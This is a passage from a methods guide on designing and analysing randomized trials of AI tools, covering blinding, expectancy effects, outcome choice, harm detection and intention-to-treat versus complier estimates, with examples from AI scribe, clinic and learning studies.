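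The main danger is that the model's training data may include the results of an old trial. Its predictions could then reflect the treatment's effect, and adjusting for them could bias the estimate. Lowe and colleagues found no sign of this in the citation trial, where scores for qualities such as good writing improved precision more than the model's direct predictions of citations. Researchers running a new trial can rule out this problem by storing the predictions before they assign anyone to an arm.

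## Blinding when people can see the AI

When people in a trial know which arm they are in, their beliefs can change how they work and what they report. Drug researchers deal with this by blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets the treatment. The comparison arm takes a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. A claims handler will know whether she has a chatbot, so researchers running an AI trial can usually blind only some of the people involved.

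### Who can be blinded

Consider a hospital testing an AI scribe, which records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note.

| Who | Is blinding feasible? | Bias it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Users (the doctors) | No, if one arm has no AI. Sometimes, if both arms have AI behind the same screen | Working differently, or reporting a better experience, because of beliefs about the tool |
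| People they serve (the patients) | No, if they must agree to a recording. Sometimes, if the AI works in the background and nobody has to disclose it | Saying less to the doctor, or rating the visit differently, because of the AI |
| Data collectors | Usually, if they work away from the clinic | Questioning one arm more closely, or recording doubtful answers in the AI's favour |
| Outcome judges | Usually, unless the work itself reveals the arm | Scoring the same work higher or lower because AI helped to produce it |
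| Analysts | Almost always, if the data call the arms A and B | Choosing exclusions or adjustments that give the hoped-for result |

Blinding the judges doesn't make up for unblinded users. If a doctor takes more care over her notes because the scribe excites her, a blinded judge will correctly score them higher, and the software will get the credit. Paskov and colleagues regard blinding judges and analysts, which practitioners suggested to them, as a partial remedy. Blinding analysts takes little effort, but usage logs in their data will reveal which arm is which, since only one arm has any. A colleague can hold the logs back until the main comparison is finished.

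Comparing two AI tools removes part of the problem even without blinding. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) ran a crossover trial of two scribes with 160 clinicians, who knew which one they were using. Both groups had AI, so a general belief in AI is unlikely to explain a difference between the two scribes, although a brand's reputation could.

### When expectations are part of the effect

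An expectancy effect is a change in behaviour or reporting caused by what people believe about the AI. Researchers running explanatory trials treat it as a confound, a cause of differences between the arms other than the tool itself, while those running pragmatic trials usually count it as part of the effect. Paskov and colleagues say it weakens internal validity when readers take the result as a measure of the model alone.

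The insurer from the earlier examples shows where each position holds. Suppose its assistant raises on-time settlement by 6 percentage points in a one-month trial. The software accounts for 2 points, and the other 4 come from handlers who work harder because they think they have the latest technology. If the supplier advertises that its model raises on-time settlement by 6 points, the advertisement is wrong, because a less capable product with the same publicity would have produced 4 of those points.

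The insurer, however, is paying for settled claims, whatever causes them. At the prices given earlier, it breaks even at 4 points, so a lasting gain of 6 would justify the purchase. But if the enthusiasm wears off after three months of a one-year licence and the gain falls to 2 points, the average gain is (3 × 6 + 9 × 2) / 12, or 3 points, and the insurer loses money. An estimate used for a purchase should therefore include the effect of expectancy only to the extent that it would last in ordinary use. A longer trial that reports each month separately can show whether the effect lasts.

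Disappointment in the comparison arm biases the result on either view. If handlers who hoped for the assistant and didn't get it slow down by 1 point, the trial adds that point to the measured gain. The insurer will never get that part of the gain, because handlers who had never been offered the assistant would not have slowed down. Promising everyone access after the trial may help, as long as people in the comparison arm don't put off work until the assistant arrives.

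### Experiments with sham AI

Researchers have measured expectancy effects by telling people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles while an AI supposedly watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to their stress. In the second of two experiments, the 75 people in the analysis expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way (61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without), but afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the sham AI.

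Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, attached electrodes to people's fingers and falsely told them that an AI was using their stress levels to set the pace of a letter-recognition task. The 64 participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, averaged over estimates made before and after the task. The sham AI had a small effect on actual performance. Participants responded in 604 milliseconds with it and 611 without it, and got 90.1% right compared with 89.4%. For comparison, practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session.

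Kloft and colleagues told about half of the participants that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but this group also expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, people who had to show they understood the warning were less optimistic, but on average they still expected the AI to make them faster. Introducing the AI cautiously is therefore unlikely to remove expectancy effects from a trial.

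An AI label can raise people's expectations of even a familiar device. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which the researchers described in some rounds as having AI support. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their expected performance at about 5.6 with the supposed AI and 3.6 without it. Their speed, error rates and workload ratings barely differed. In interviews, however, some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster" with AI, and nobody suspected a trick. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

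These shams were believable because the supposed AI worked invisibly and the sessions were short. A chatbot, however, has to answer questions. If a sham chatbot gives useless answers, users will realize it is a sham within minutes, and if it gives useful ones, it is no longer a placebo. Plausible but wrong answers would be dangerous in a clinic. Over several weeks, users would also discuss it with colleagues and compare it with the chatbots on their phones. Even in Kloft and colleagues' session of about 70 minutes, only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI.

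A more workable approach is to give people a real model and vary what they hear about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families and to a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a modest one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

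The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no statistically significant effect. The description's estimated effect was about a third as large as the model's, however, so the study doesn't rule out a modest influence. Morabito and colleagues also suggest that expectations matter more when an AI gives advice, because users decide whether to follow it and their trust directly affects the result. Expectations can therefore change objective outcomes too, particularly with tools that recommend decisions.

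### Two AI scribes and usual documentation

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two AI scribes with usual documentation in a pragmatic trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or neither for two months from November 2024, balancing the arms on writing time, burnout and clinic days per week. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. The primary outcome was time spent writing each note, which the records software logged automatically. Questionnaires covered burnout, task load and exhaustion.

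| Difference from usual documentation (95% interval) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time per note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and working conditions, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load, 0 to 400, lower is better | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4, lower is better | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

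Physicians with DAX Copilot saved little or no time, yet they reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla. Even Nabla's saving was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the comparison arm. For a physician who writes 15 notes a day, that 23-second difference is less than 6 minutes a day.

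The lack of blinding matters more for the questionnaires than for the logged time because the questionnaires measure the physician's own judgement. If she believes AI ought to make her job easier, she may report less exhaustion after an identical week. Her beliefs can affect the logged time only by changing how she works, for example if she checks the drafts less carefully because she trusts the scribe. The log also avoids the kind of mistake METR's developers made when they judged their own speed.

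Disappointment at not getting a scribe may have widened the gap in the questionnaire responses. According to a preprint of *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the researchers recruited through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders. Many of those who joined probably wanted a scribe, but a third of all participants had to work without one.

The relief may still have been real. A scribe could make a visit less tiring without making the note quicker to finish, because the physician no longer has to listen and type at once. Physicians in the trial said that the scribes helped them engage with patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians using scribes with 6,770 others, and quotes one of its researchers as saying that the time saved is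 unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. A real reduction in effort and an expectancy effect would both fit that pattern, and the UCLA trial can't separate them. Lukac and colleagues say that the questionnaire results need confirmation in larger trials.

Comparing the two scribes with each other also helps somewhat, because physicians in both scribe arms knew they had AI. Time per note was 7.8% lower with Nabla than with DAX Copilot, though the interval for that difference almost reached zero. A general belief in AI can't easily explain the difference.

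Self-reported time savings can be far larger than logged ones. In a pilot at a single medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found from logs that users saved 13.6 minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most users reported saving hours each week outside the clinic alone. The log analysis covered only heavy users, who should have saved the most.

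Patients weren't blinded either. UCLA Health reports that fewer than 10% of them declined the scribe, so they evidently knew about it. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* describes a follow-up study that compares patients' ratings of their physicians' communication across the arms. Those ratings have the same weakness as the physicians' questionnaires. A patient who hears that the software lets her doctor stop typing may look for signs of attention, and one who dislikes being recorded may rate the doctor lower.

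### When the writing reveals the arm

Outcome judges are easier to blind, but removing names from the work may not be enough. TechTarget describes a study in which blinded raters scored notes that clinicians and 11 AI scribes had produced from the same recorded visits. A rater who reads many notes may learn to recognize the AI-written ones by their full sentences, tidy headings and lack of abbreviations. People who use AI often leave its wording largely intact. When Morabito and colleagues had participants write a job-application message with a model's help, most of what participants submitted closely matched the model's text.

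A judge who recognizes AI writing could be biased in either direction. Morabito and colleagues cite research in which people gave content lower ratings when it carried an AI label, regardless of its quality, but a judge who admires AI might do the opposite. Researchers can limit this bias and measure what remains:

1. Before scoring, someone outside the judging team puts every text into the same template, removes decorative formatting, expands abbreviations and corrects spelling. The same rules apply to both arms. If a language model does the editing, a person checks that it hasn't added or removed any facts.
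2. Judges score each text and then guess which arm it came from, with a reason for the guess. Asking for the guess first would draw their attention to the arm.
3. The report states how often the guesses were right, separately for each arm. A judge who always guesses "AI" will be right about every text in one arm and none in the other.

Suppose judges see 100 notes from each arm and correctly identify the arm for 70 in each. If they recognize a share k of the notes and guess at random on the rest, the share they get right will be about k + (1 − k)/2. For 70%, k is 0.4, so the judges were in effect unblinded for 40% of the notes. If all 200 guesses were random and independent, usually between 43% and 57% would be correct.

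A high rate of correct guesses can reflect the quality of the notes rather than their style. If AI improves the notes and judges expect it to, they will guess "AI" whenever a note is good, and they will often be right. The reasons judges give for their guesses help to distinguish the two cases. Standardizing the notes can remove a real benefit, since a clear layout may help the next doctor who reads them. If readability matters to the decision, a second set of judges can score the original texts for readability alone.

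Researchers can also test how much style affects the scores. They can take a sample of notes from both arms and prepare two versions of each with the same facts, one in the AI's style and one in a doctor's. Different judges then score the two versions. If the AI's style alone adds 4 points and the AI arm leads by 6, most of the lead could come from style.

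## Choosing outcomes that capture benefit and harm

Even when blinded judges score clinical notes fairly, an AI scribe that writes clear, complete notes will raise the scores whether or not patients get better care. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want the tool to improve and how directly they can measure it with the resources they have.

### From accepted advice to better health

Outcomes range from those close to the tool to those close to the purpose of the work. The table shows four for a clinic that gives its staff an AI adviser, starting with the closest to the tool.

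| Outcome | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of suggestions | Share of the AI's advice that clinicians follow | They may follow bad advice |
| Quality of the written product | Score for the note or care plan | The AI may write well about a poor examination |
| Decisions | Tests ordered and drugs prescribed | Extra tests may find nothing |
| Results for the person served | Recovery or complications | A short or small trial may miss a real change |

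Acceptance is easy to measure and available at once. Recovery takes longer and depends on much besides the clinician, so a trial needs far more people to detect a change in it. Medical trials therefore sometimes measure an earlier outcome, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of the one researchers care about, called the target outcome. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that surrogates leave the effect on the target outcome uncertain. Trials that use surrogates also tend to be small and short, so they provide little information about harm.

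A surrogate outcome works if the tool's effect on it reliably predicts the tool's effect on the target outcome. For example, doctors' decisions to give a drug can be a surrogate for deaths if a large trial has already measured how the drug affects the death rate. In the GISSI trial of heart-attack patients, streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.3 percentage points. If an AI tool had led doctors of that period to give the drug to 1,000 more such patients, researchers could have expected about 23 fewer deaths without counting them.

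Even if two outcomes go together in ordinary records, one may be a poor substitute for the other in a trial, because AI can change how they are related. Suppose doctors ask about allergies in 60 of every 100 visits and write down the answer each time, so an allergy entry reliably shows that the doctor asked. Then an AI scribe starts adding "no known allergies" to 35 of the other 40 notes. The share of notes with an allergy entry rises from 60% to 95%, but doctors ask no more often, and the next doctor may trust an entry that nobody checked.

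*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two general forms of this problem. AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text, and a test may cover only the part of a job that the model makes easier. In either case, higher scores in a trial do not show that people became more capable.

### The Nigerian trial

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested an AI second opinion at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and judged the same care plans in several ways. The 21 health workers in the trial had three-year diplomas. People with this training usually work under a nurse or physician, but in some rural public clinics they are the main provider. Between January and May 2025, 660 patients went through these steps:

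1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan with a likely diagnosis, tests to order and treatments, some of which depended on the test results.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it.
3. A physician examined the patient separately, wrote another plan and treated the patient. Nobody acted on the health worker's plans.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered them.
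5. Later that day or the next, the physician read any new results and rated both versions of the health worker's plan, without being told which was which.

Every patient had one plan written without AI and one written after AI feedback, so chance determined only which plan the physician read first. Until February 25, a software error put the unassisted plan first every time. The researchers therefore used the physicians' ratings only for the 491 later patients.

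Comparing two plans for the same patient removes differences between patients, but it probably favours the AI. Health workers might have improved their plans on a second look without any AI, and they may have taken less care over a first draft they knew they could revise.

Using the tool, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of encounters, they said the AI helped them provide better care, but other measures were less favourable.

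| Measure | Without AI | Change with AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **On-site physicians, later patients** | | |
| Plans with any error | 64.2% | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Plans missing a medication | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Plans missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| **Laboratory tests, all eligible patients** | | |
| Malaria tests for people who apparently didn't have it | 52.2% | −3.8 |
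| Urinary infection tests for people who apparently didn't have it | 7.1% | +3.7 |
| Anemia tests for people who apparently didn't have it | 8.2% | +5.1 |
| Patients with anemia whom the plan would not have tested | 10.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Wrong treatment for any of the three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 (not significant) |
| **Academic reviewers, 59 selected patients** | | |
| Plans with any error | 63.4% | −15.8 |
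| **On-site physicians, the same 59 patients** | | |
| Plans with any error | 93.2% | −3.6 (not significant) |

The on-site physicians found errors in most of the unassisted plans, so the AI had many errors it could have helped prevent. The 95% interval for its effect on the share of plans with errors runs from a decrease of about 4 percentage points to an increase of about 2, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The physicians were somewhat better than chance at guessing which plan had AI help and tended to favour the plan they believed had it. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

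The laboratory tests support the same conclusion. The AI led health workers to drop from their plans 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which would have saved money if anyone had followed those plans. It also led them to add 27 anemia tests. Only one of these (3.7%) was positive, compared with about 11% among everyone the researchers screened, so the AI was no good at identifying the patients who needed the test. Because the trial took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, it can't show whether the AI would have caught more cases at other times of year.

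The academic reviewers were three doctors with postgraduate training in family and community medicine. They had the physician's notes and the test results but never met the patients. They rated plans for 59 patients. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had judged the unassisted plan very harmful or had seen a big difference between the unassisted and AI-assisted plans. The reviewers found far fewer errors in the AI-assisted plans, while the physicians who had met the same patients saw little change.

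The two groups disagreed less about serious harm. The reviewers estimated that the AI cut the share of plans that risked long-term harm by 8.4 percentage points. The physicians estimated a cut of 6.5 points, which could be due to chance. Their estimate for errors of any kind is based on only 59 patients and is also compatible with a fall of up to 13 points. The disagreement is a concern, but its size is uncertain.

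Much of the disagreement between the reviewers and the physicians seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI often recommended more care. The reviewers rated these recommendations higher than the physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' longer training may have made them more alert to future risks, or that the physicians knew from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to succeed. Following the patients could have shown who was right, but the physicians treated everyone, so the trial has no patient outcomes to compare. The Kenyan clinic trial avoided this problem by comparing treatment failures between patients whose clinicians had AI and patients whose clinicians didn't.

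Acceptance of advice would have been the most misleading outcome. The AI made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. A language model classified 53% of all suggestions as ones that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed.

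### Skills after the AI is gone

A trial can miss harm if it measures even a well-chosen outcome too early. People who perform well with an AI may learn less or lose skills they already had, and this shows only when they have to work without it.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in late 2023. They assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Everyone then took a closed-book exam on similar problems in the same session. Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice and worse in the exam than those with only books and notes, but didn't believe they had learned less. The chatbot answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly, yet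 the researchers found little sign that its mistakes had misled students in the exam. They concluded that the harm came mainly from students asking for answers instead of working them out.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the gap between the arms was widest on questions about finding errors in code. This result is worrying for employers who expect staff to check what an AI writes.

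Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then removed the AI without warning. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI helped weak participants pass that filter. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison arm and 6 of 191 from the AI arm. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17.

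AI can increase learning as well as reduce it. In the experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those with AI knew more afterwards, and still did a week later.

| Experiment | While AI was available | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice score about 42%, compared with 28% without AI | Exam score about 27%, compared with 32% |
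| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | About 65%, compared with 28% | About 32% in both arms |
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear difference in time taken | Quiz score 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved with AI | 71% solved, compared with 77% |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Essays rated 0.34 standard deviations better | Test score 7.2 points higher at once and 3.9 points higher a week later |

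How people use the AI may explain the different results. The undergraduates mostly asked it to explain things, and the few who had it write for them showed no lasting gain. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI arm who mainly asked for answers did worst after losing access to it. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked only for hints may have been more motivated to begin with. The comparison between Bastani and colleagues' two tutors is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the tutors. Hints prevented the harm but didn't raise exam scores.

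These experiments tested people within minutes or a week, so they don't show the effects of years of use. However, *StudentBench* (2026), which found equal immediate gains from AI and human tutors on material for an American graduate admissions test, points out that AI tutors can be out of date before researchers publish long-term results. An employer may still want to know whether staff can do the job after a year of using AI, even if the software has since changed.

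How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people will have to work unaided. Suppose an assistant raises success from 50% to 60%, but staff who have grown used to it succeed only 45% of the time without it. If it is unavailable for a share d of their work, the net gain is 10(1 − d) − 5d percentage points, which is positive when d is less than two thirds. Outages alone will therefore rarely cancel the benefit of such a tool. The stronger reasons to worry about lost skill are that trainees may never learn the job and that staff may stop noticing the AI's mistakes.

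A trial can test for both by ending with the same supervised task for everyone, done without AI, and then asking them to find known errors in some AI output. Supervision is essential because participants may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of people in the comparison arm did so, and some used it for the quiz itself. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

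### How to look for harm

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the latest checklist for reporting trials, warns that randomized trials usually have too few people and too short a follow-up to estimate harms well. Many trials also look for harms carelessly. The paper cites a review in which 28% of 184 drug trials in leading journals gave no details of how they collected data on harm.

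The first remedy is to name particular harms in advance. An outcome such as "a claim refused although the policy covered it, as judged by an auditor who doesn't know the trial arm" can be counted the same way for everyone, while "safety problems" is too vague to count.

Researchers also have to look for these harms, because people don't reliably report them. In the Nigerian trial, health workers reported an AI error in only about three of 642 encounters, perhaps because each report required a written explanation. When the researchers asked them directly at the end, 10 of 18 agreed that the AI had made errors. To look for harms, researchers can ask every participant the same questions at fixed times, or audit a random sample of work from both arms. If they checked only the AI users' work, they would find more harm there simply because they had looked harder.

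Follow-up has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may take three months to appeal, so a one-month trial that counts successful appeals will record almost none.

### When nothing bad happens

Suppose 3,000 people use a tool and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If each user's true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper 95% limit as 3/n when there are no events in n people and n is above 30. If a million people then adopted the tool, 1,000 of them would be harmed at that rate.

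The calculation counts only trial participants who used the AI, and it assumes that researchers would have noticed every case. If they would have noticed only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. The calculation also treats users as independent, so a result from 3,000 people in a few large offices may be much less reassuring.

The rule of three cannot show whether a treatment causes harms that also occur without it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients who received the drug. If none had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. An AI trial needs a comparison arm for the same reason, because officials also refuse valid claims without AI.

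For these more common harms, researchers can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable worsening. Suppose the insurer now wrongly refuses 4% of claims and decides it could justify an increase of at most 1 percentage point. The tool passes if the whole 95% interval for the increase lies below 1 point.

With 1,000 claims in each arm and an observed increase of 0.2 points, the interval would run from 1.5 points better to 1.9 points worse. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes increases well above the margin, so the tool hasn't passed. With 6,000 claims in each arm, the interval for the same result would run from 0.5 points better to 0.9 points worse, and the tool would pass. A margin of half a point would require about four times as many claims, and clustering by handler would raise the number required for either margin.

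Researchers can easily set a generous margin because a strict one costs too much to test. Stating the margin as a number of people makes this harder. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, a 1-percentage-point margin means accepting up to 1,000 more wrongful refusals a year, and whoever sets it should have to explain what those customers get in return. A tool can also stay within the margin because hardly anyone used it, since low use dilutes any harm along with the benefit.

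### Harm to some users and to other people

An average can hide harm to a minority. If a tool raises success by 5 points for 90% of workers and lowers it by 20 points for the other 10%, the average gain is 2.5 points. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which business advice from GPT-4 helped Kenyan small businesses that were already doing well and made results worse for weaker ones. A development agency that looked only at the average could harm the people it most wanted to help.

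Researchers should name a few vulnerable groups in advance, such as new staff or customers who use a second language. Testing 20 groups afterwards would produce about one false alarm on average, even if the tool harmed nobody. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If a group contains one in ten participants, its interval will be about three times as wide as the interval for everyone. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies within subgroups as well. If only 150 of the 3,000 users are new staff and none of them comes to harm, the true rate for new staff could still be 2%. Researchers can recruit extra people from a group they especially need to protect.

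Other people may be harmed in ways that neither the user nor the person served would notice. In the Nigerian trial, the extra tests for urinary infection cost only about 50 cents each, and one of the 15 found a case. On those figures the testing might be worthwhile, but Abaluck and colleagues point out that counting patients' time or the spread of antibiotic resistance in the community could reverse that conclusion.

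In an office, AI use may burden colleagues, such as the reviewers who had to check more code at firms that adopted AI agents. An insurer whose handlers send AI-written letters should count calls to its helpline from confused customers. If the same helpline serves both arms, its staff may become slower for everyone, and comparing the arms will miss that harm. Randomizing whole branches, each with its own helpline, would reveal it.

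### Choosing one primary outcome and a few harms

Researchers need to settle the outcomes before they assign anyone to an arm. The steps below use the insurer as an example.

1. **Start with the person served.** Customers want the correct decision without a long wait, so the target outcome is a correct decision within 30 days of the claim.
2. **Check whether the trial can measure it.** Auditors can review a random sample of claims from each arm. If they couldn't, the insurer might use the closest earlier outcome that previous trials had shown to predict correct decisions, and still collect the target for as many claims as possible.
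3. **Look for ways the AI could raise the score without helping.** An auditor who reads only the handler's summary might reward good writing, so she should see the customer's original evidence instead.
4. **Define the outcome completely.** *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks for its subject, how researchers measure it, the form of each participant's result, how they combine the results and when. Here, an auditor blinded to the arm marks each sampled claim as correct and on time or not, and the researchers compare the percentages for claims filed in the trial's first six months.
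5. **List possible harms with the people who might suffer them.** Handlers, customers and helpline staff will each think of different ones. Keep the few that are most serious or most likely, and include at least one that takes time to appear.
6. **Give each harm a method and a standard.** For the insurer, the list might look like this:

| Harm | How researchers look for it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
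| Valid claims refused | Blinded audit of both arms, with appeals counted for six months after the decision | Increase of less than 1 percentage point |
| Private details sent to the wrong person | Check of a random sample of letters, plus all complaints | Report the highest rate the data allow, even if there are no cases |
| Handlers less able to work alone | Supervised test without AI after six months | Average score no more than 3 points lower out of 100 |
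| More work for the helpline | Calls per 100 claims, by branch | Increase of less than 5% |

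## Analysing by assignment and by use

By the end of a trial, some people in the AI arm will never have opened the tool, and some in the comparison arm will have used a chatbot anyway. Researchers can compare people by the arm they were randomly assigned to or by whether they used AI. Comparing by use can make a small gain look large, or even make a harmful tool look helpful.

### Why assignment comes first

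Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but what people do afterwards isn't random. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts early farming experiments, in which researchers assigned fertilizer to plots, with economics, where people choose different treatments because they differ to begin with. He uses the economist Roy's example of people choosing between hunting and fishing. If everyone chooses the work that brings them the larger catch, comparing the average catches of hunters and fishers doesn't show what a typical person would gain by switching.

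An employee with an AI licence similarly chooses whether to use the tool. She may decide against it because she is overworked, writes poor prompts or is already good at her job. Each of these reasons also affects how well she would do without it.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. Nobody changes groups because of what they do later, so the groups stay as comparable as randomization made them. This works only if researchers keep collecting results from people who stop using the tool.

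The analysis also suits an employer deciding whether to buy licences, because the estimate already allows for staff who will ignore the tool.

### Four estimates from one trial

Suppose the insurer runs a larger trial, with 1,000 claims handlers in each arm, and counts how many clear their backlog. Some handlers never use AI. Others always use it, even in the comparison arm, where they use their own chatbot. The rest, whom statisticians call compliers, use it only if assigned to it.

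| Kind of handler | Number in each arm | Successes in the AI arm | Successes in the comparison arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use AI | 200 | 110 (55%) | 110 (55%) |
| Always use AI | 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Use AI only if assigned to it | 600 | 420 (70%) | 360 (60%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 630 (63%) |

The intention-to-treat estimate is 69% minus 63%, or 6 percentage points.

The complier effect is the average effect on the 600. The other two kinds of handler do equally well in both arms, so all 60 extra successes come from the compliers, and 60 out of 600 is 10 points. In a real trial, researchers can't see which handlers are compliers, but they can see that 80% of the AI arm and 20% of the comparison arm used AI. The difference is the share of people whose use depended on their assignment:

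complier effect = difference in success ÷ difference in use = 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points

Researchers can also work out how often compliers succeed, even though they can't identify individual compliers. In the AI arm, 580 of the 800 users cleared their backlog. The users in the comparison arm are all handlers who always use AI, and 160 of those 200 succeeded. Random assignment should have put about the same number of these handlers in the AI arm, so subtracting them leaves 420 successes among 600 compliers, or 70%. The same subtraction for non-users shows that 360 of 600 compliers succeeded without AI, or 60%.

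A per-protocol analysis keeps only the people who followed their assignment. These are the 800 users in the AI arm, of whom 72.5% succeeded, and the 800 non-users in the comparison arm, of whom 470 (58.75%) succeeded. The estimated effect is 13.75 percentage points.

The fourth method compares users with non-users, regardless of arm. Of the 1,000 handlers who used AI, 740 (74%) succeeded, compared with 580 (58%) of the 1,000 who didn't, a difference of 16 percentage points.

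The last two figures are too high because they compare different kinds of people. The per-protocol analysis drops the weakest handlers from the AI arm and the strongest from the comparison arm. Of those who remain, a quarter of the AI arm always use AI and a quarter of the comparison arm never do, and the always-users outperform the never-users by 25 points. That adds 6.25 points to the estimate even if the AI has no effect. When researchers compare by actual use, both shares rise to 40%, which adds 10 points.

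The next table keeps the same handlers and changes only what the AI does to the compliers.

| Estimate, in percentage points | AI adds 10 | AI makes no difference | AI takes away 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Complier effect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Per-protocol | 13.75 | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| By actual use | 16 | 10 | 4 |

In the last column, the AI makes compliers do 10 points worse, yet users do 4 points better than non-users. If struggling handlers are the ones who turn to AI, the bias runs the other way, and comparing by use will make a good tool look bad. Removing people who broke the trial's rules, as some practitioners do, turns the main result into a per-protocol estimate.

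The 6-point and 10-point figures are both correct. The insurer needs the 6-point figure to decide whether to buy licences, and the 10-point figure is more useful to someone asking what the tool does for people who take it up. The 10-point figure doesn't apply to everyone, because the trial doesn't show how the constant users would do without AI or how the refusers would do with it. For the same reason, the trial can't predict the effect of making the tool compulsory.

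*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis and the complier effect as a sensitivity check, with the two reported separately. The term "sensitivity check" is slightly misleading, because a sensitivity analysis in the ICH guidance on estimands tests the assumptions behind a single estimand, and the complier effect is a different estimand. A gap between the two estimates, such as 6 and 10, therefore doesn't mean that either is unreliable.

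### What the complier effect assumes

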